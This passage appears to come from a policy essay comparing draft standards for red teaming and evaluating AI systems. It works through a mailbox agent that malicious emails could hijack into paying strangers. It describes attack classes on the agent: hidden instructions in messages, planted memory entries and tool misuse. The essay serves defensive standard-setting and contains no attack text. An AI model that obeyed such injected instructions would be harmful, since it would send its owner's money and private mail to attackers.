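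The drafts also differ on how long a result stays valid. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) treats evaluation results as valid for a limited time, because a system's surroundings can change and some systems keep learning after release. It says reports should therefore explain how a result may become outdated. The public scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the draft on red teaming, doesn't mention this.

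| Case | What it tests | Process or result | Threshold | Who judges | How long a result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's TEVV outline | Any AI system | Process | None | The organisation or its assessors | No fixed period, but the report should explain how the result may age |
| ISO/IEC's red-teaming draft | Any AI system | Process | None in the public scope | Not in the public scope | Not in the public scope |
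| NIST's list of twelve risks | Generative AI | Mostly process | Each organisation sets its own | The organisation | The organisation decides |
| NIST's benchmark draft | Language models and agents, on fixed tasks | Process | None | The evaluator, often with an AI grader | For the version and settings on record |
| NIST's attack vocabulary and planned overlays | Security, by type of system | Terms and safeguards | None | The organisation | Until the system or the known attacks change |
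| NIST's uplift draft and the classified hacking tests | Frontier models, one hazard at a time | Process for uplift, result for hacking | For hacking only, and secret | Researchers for uplift, the NSA's director for hacking | For the version tested |
| Bank and medical device rules | A system in a known use | Both | The bank or manufacturer proposes one | Bank examiners and FDA reviewers | Until a significant change, with continued checks |
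| EU AI Act | High-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | Both | The provider or developer sets it in advance | The company first, then regulators | High-risk systems must stay accurate throughout their life |

If anyone sets a pass mark, it is usually an organization that knows how the system will be used, such as a bank for its credit model or a manufacturer for its retrained classifier. That organization also benefits from an easy pass mark, so an examiner or regulator has to be able to challenge it.

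### Three groups of requirements

One way to sort requirements is to change the system or its use and see which requirements still apply. "State your threat model" makes sense for both the X-ray classifier and the mailbox agent, but "alter the image slightly" makes sense only for the classifier, so it depends on the type of system. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the use, since it changes when the same classifier moves from an emergency department to routine X-rays, even though the attacks stay the same.

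Six requirements can be the same for all systems:

- *A shared vocabulary.* NIST expects a common understanding of "verification" to simplify a company's own decisions as well as its dealings with suppliers.
- *A stated threat model.* Chouldechova and colleagues divide one into three parts: what counts as a successful attack, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information they have. A team can fill in all three for a doctored X-ray or a malicious email. It should also list hazards that need no attacker.
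- *Competent and independent testers.* Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests. An outside team may recommend it but have no power to stop the release. The standard should therefore require the company to name someone who can.
- *Records.* Mistakes in how a team counted its successes are often impossible to correct later unless it logged every attempt in detail. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run experiments of their own because the logs from earlier work were insufficient.
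- *Disclosure of limits.* The report should name important risks that the team knowingly left out. It should also name those that nobody can test properly. NIST expects that evaluation may never fully settle heavily debated objectives, such as some concerning ethical behaviour.
- *Retesting after a change.* The change may be a new model, a new scanner or a new permission.

The requirements that depend on the type of AI are those for attacks, access and statistics. A red team can attack a chat model using only prompts, but it needs access to the classifier's training images to test for poisoned data. An error rate with an uncertainty interval is most of what a hospital needs for the classifier, while the agent's builder also needs to know whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

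Product names are a poor guide to a system's type, because an agent could use an X-ray classifier as a tool. Its builder would then need to test the attacks for both agents and classifiers. A standard could avoid this problem by listing attacks by ability, with one list for reading strangers' messages, another for keeping a memory, and another for spending money.

Harm, severity and the acceptable failure rate depend on use. Suppose an agent pays a stranger in response to 0.1% of malicious emails. A household that receives 100 such emails a year and limits each payment to $50 would lose about

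$$0.001\times 100\times \$50=\$5$$

a year. A company that receives 5,000 and allows payments of up to $20,000 could lose $100,000. The software and the attack success rate are identical, but only the household could reasonably accept them.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with risks whose definition is open to dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that the researchers considered harmful in any context, such as leaks of private information. A committee can require a company to define hate speech before testing for it, but one definition is unlikely to suit both an AI tutor for children and an AI research assistant for historians.

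### Five views of what to standardise

A single general process standard would cover a new kind of AI as soon as it appeared. A company with a classifier, a chat model and an agent could train its staff in one procedure, and its customers would know which documents to request. NIST also wants its terms to match those used in fields such as medical care and nuclear energy, because AI test results increasingly appear in those fields' reports and audits.

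ISO and IEC are building on a general base with parts for particular types of system, such as *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* on text generators. This lets a committee describe prompt attacks without requiring X-ray software to be tested for them, and revise one part without reopening the others.

Supporters of sector rules can reply that neither arrangement determines what results are acceptable. Bank examiners and FDA reviewers know what harm mistakes can do in their fields, and the FDA can keep a product off the market. A standards committee can't do that, and its members can't know every use.

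Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams examine whole systems, starting before they are built. In the first of seven stages, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. In the last, it asks what will happen to stored data and to people who relied on the old system. A hospital might learn from the early questions that it needs another radiologist more than a classifier, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

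Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. Their main example is *phishing*, in which a criminal's email tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

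Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context separately. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could therefore help a propagandist. They want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, placed where attackers use a model's output.

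They would still use red teams, but to give early warning of what attackers can newly do. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer would prefer not to find out how dangerous its own model is. If it built the best possible hacking tool around the model, it might have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous.

There was also a case for waiting in January 2024, when Feffer and colleagues compared six well-known red-teaming exercises and found that they differed in purpose, threat model, team and reporting. In some, members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while developers red-teamed two of the models for six to seven months. The researchers warned that presenting such a loosely defined activity as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

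But they asked for public guidelines rather than concluding that red teaming could not be standardised. They wrote a list of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, and proposed a minimum report covering the resources the team used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the system had undergone.

Much of what they wanted now exists, at least in draft. OWASP has published a manual with phases and measures, NIST has an indexed vocabulary of attacks, and ISO and IEC have started their specification. The disagreement of 2024 is therefore no longer a good reason to delay common terms and reports, though it still justifies caution about common scores and tester qualifications, which remain unsettled.

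### From a model's result to a product's

A test of a model measures only part of the risk in a product. Let $H$ be the event that a malicious email takes control of an agent's model, and $F$ the event that the resulting payment gets past the agent's other safeguards. The probability of a fraudulent payment is

$$P(H)\times P(F\mid H).$$

Suppose the model's developer reports that 5% of malicious emails take control of the model. The agent's builder has tested the other safeguards separately, and they let through 10% of forged payment requests. Multiplying the two figures gives an attack success rate of 0.5%. But emails that take control of the model may also be better than average at producing payment requests that look normal. If 60% of those requests get through, the true rate is 3%, six times as high. The builder can measure the true rate only by attacking the complete agent.

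*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, also describes red teaming as going beyond safety benchmarks for models by carrying out real-world attacks on complete systems. This description favours the views that start from deployed systems or their uses. A general standard can accommodate it by requiring every report to state whether the team attacked a model or a system.

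Testing models can still be useful. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, so blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for memorised copyrighted text and for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They also think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection.

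The mailbox agent's main weakness is prompt injection. The model's developer could make the model harder to hijack, but a rule only for deployed systems would place no duty on the developer, and sector rules have the same gap.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments has also weakened since 2024. They assumed that a developer who discovered a dangerous hacking ability in a model could not prevent its misuse. Under the current American framework, companies that run critical infrastructure can get such a model before the public does, which may give them time to repair their systems.

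Both papers argue from examples and earlier research, and neither measures how often a model's test results carry over to products. Researchers could measure this by running the same 500 attacks on a bare model and on ten products built with it. If the products ranked in roughly the same order after the developer changed the model, buyers could rely on model tests more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

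### Comparing scores from different teams

There is more evidence on scores, and most of it is discouraging. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that attack success rates may not be comparable when they come from different numbers of attempts or different judges. A judge's accuracy can also vary between models. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, automatic judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. The researchers therefore recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method.

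The choice of attacks matters too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) proposes, for the example of a bank's chatbot, measuring one success rate for prompts about banking and another for unrelated prompts, then combining the two for a complete picture.

Reporting both rates is sensible, but the combined figure can mislead. Suppose attacks succeed with 4% of banking prompts and 30% of unrelated ones. A team that tries 300 banking prompts and 100 unrelated ones will report

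$$\frac{12+30}{400}=10.5\%.$$

If another team reverses the numbers, it will report 23.5% for the same chatbot. Srivastava and colleagues at the technology company Infosys also warn that a score applies to only one session and may not be reproducible. Averaging repeated sessions would reduce that variation, but the two teams' scores could still differ because they chose different prompts.

A general standard can require teams to disclose these choices, which lets readers reject bad comparisons. Good comparisons also require someone to set the choices for a particular type of system, and usually for a particular task. A standard with separate parts for each type of system could set some of them, and sector rules could set more. Testing whole systems makes comparison harder, because two banks' chatbots may have different tools and safeguards.

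Many red teams don't need a score, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red teaming from their criticism. A standard that required a success rate from every team might encourage testers to send thousands of easy prompts instead of looking for something new.

### Whether a required process finds more flaws

The case for a process standard depends on teams finding more problems when they plan, record and report their work. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied offer some indirect evidence for this. Testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and didn't test for more difficult risks. A required plan that set aside time for each risk would probably have helped. But the public testers and the experts also differed in skill and access, so comparing them can't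 isolate the effect of planning.

All six exercises uncovered problems, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. So better findings may do little good unless someone is required to act on them. Feffer and colleagues also repeat an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may make people share less about their weaknesses. An engineer who expects a certificate to depend on the report has a reason to leave out the part of the system that worries them most.

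Researchers could test directly whether a process standard helps red teams find more flaws. They could plant 20 flaws in copies of an agent, randomly assign teams to follow the standard or work as they liked, and count the flaws each team found. If the counts for similar teams had a standard deviation of three, the researchers would need about 17 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of three flaws. To detect an improvement of one flaw, they would need about 140 teams in each group, which few sponsors would pay for.

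NIST (2026) published a proposal in January for evaluating the development of AI standards, with examples of how to measure a standard's impact. Such evaluations matter most for the single general standard, which consists almost entirely of process requirements. Sector rules depend on them less, because a supervisor can also look at outcomes such as loan defaults or missed diagnoses.

### Keeping up with the technology

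Formal standards have been slow to produce. ISO and IEC spent more than five years on their general part on testing AI, and more than three years passed between the Commission's first request and its citation of a European standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, went to national members for comment in May. Less formal documents take less time. OWASP opened its manual for comment in the summer of 2026 and published it in October, and NIST drafted a new edition of its attack vocabulary about 20 months after the last.

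Slow revision does little harm to a rule such as "record every attempt", which will make as much sense in ten years as it does now. Lists of attacks go out of date quickly, so the separate parts for each type of AI are the hardest to keep current. Thresholds also go out of date. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that policymakers had settled "rather arbitrarily" on $10^{26}$ training operations as the point where risks become serious, and the EU chose a figure ten times lower.

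A general standard could require testers to use the latest edition of a separate attack list. Standards bodies already allow this through undated references, which always mean the latest edition. But NIST's outline limits its formal references to existing ISO documents, so the list would have to come from ISO or appear only as advice. Whoever maintained the list could also change companies' duties without a vote by the committee. A company might reasonably ask for several months' notice before it had to test for each new attack.

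Supervisors have an advantage here because they can ask a new question at the next inspection, but their written guidance can still lag, as it did for AI devices and for banks' use of generative AI.

### A specification for the mailbox agent

The specification below is for the agent that reads its owner's mail and pays household bills. The last column shows whether each line could apply to all systems, depends on the type of system, or depends on the use. The figures are illustrative.

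| Item | Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Use published definitions, and name the edition | Nothing: all systems |
| Target | Name the exact version and everything connected to it | Nothing: all systems |
| Threat model | State who might attack, with what access, resources and aim; list hazards that need no attacker | Nothing: all systems |
| Testers | Use people who did not build the product and who have found at least 6 of 10 flaws planted in a copy | Nothing: all systems |
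| Attack classes | Hide instructions in messages and attachments, plant false entries in the agent's memory, and try to misuse its tools | Type |
| Access | Let testers send messages and watch the agent's actions, but not change the owner's instructions | Type |
| Containment | Use pretend money and block every route to real mailboxes and banks | Type |
| Judge | Let a program check whether the forbidden action happened, and have a person read 100 of the records | Type |
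| Statistics | Report the success rate per attempt, and the share of scenarios in which any of 100 attempts succeeded | Type |
| Harms | Cover stolen money, exposed private mail and unpaid bills | Use |
| Severity | Give the worst rating to a payment to a stranger that the owner never sees | Use |
| Honest mistakes | Include 300 genuine but confusing bills, such as duplicates and reminders | Use |
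| Pass mark | Allow no payment to a stranger in 3,000 attacks, and require correct handling of at least 98% of genuine bills | Use |
| Records | Keep the date, input, output and verdict for every attempt | Nothing: all systems |
| Limits | List what nobody tested, and why | Nothing: all systems |
| Disclosure | Give the full report to a named person who can stop the release, and give buyers a summary that includes the limits | Nothing: all systems |
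| Retest | Test again when the system, its use or the known attacks change | Nothing: all systems |

A committee could publish the eight lines that apply to all systems without knowing what the product was. The maker of the X-ray classifier could keep those eight and replace the other nine. A company that used the same agent to pay its suppliers could also keep the five lines on type, and would need to rewrite only the four on use.

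If the true success rate were 0.1%, 3,000 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time, so meeting the pass mark is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. That might be enough for a household with a $50 limit. But the evidence applies only to attacks like those the team tried, and a weak team could easily run 3,000 poor attacks and pass a vulnerable system.

The planted flaws are meant to exclude such a team. If its testers have a 30% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, they will find at least six of ten only about 5% of the time. A team with a 70% chance per flaw will qualify about 85% of the time. This gives an assessor firmer evidence than a list of the testers' qualifications, though finding flaws that somebody knew how to plant is weaker evidence of skill at finding new ones. European standards writers might also have trouble including this requirement,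 since the Commission's checklist discourages requirements about competence.

It is less clear who should write the four lines on use. The AI Act probably doesn't class a household agent as high-risk, few households could judge whether 3,000 attacks are enough, and the builder benefits from a lenient pass mark. The owner's bank may be the best candidate because it knows how often payment fraud occurs, sometimes bears the loss, and could refuse payments from agents that haven't passed.
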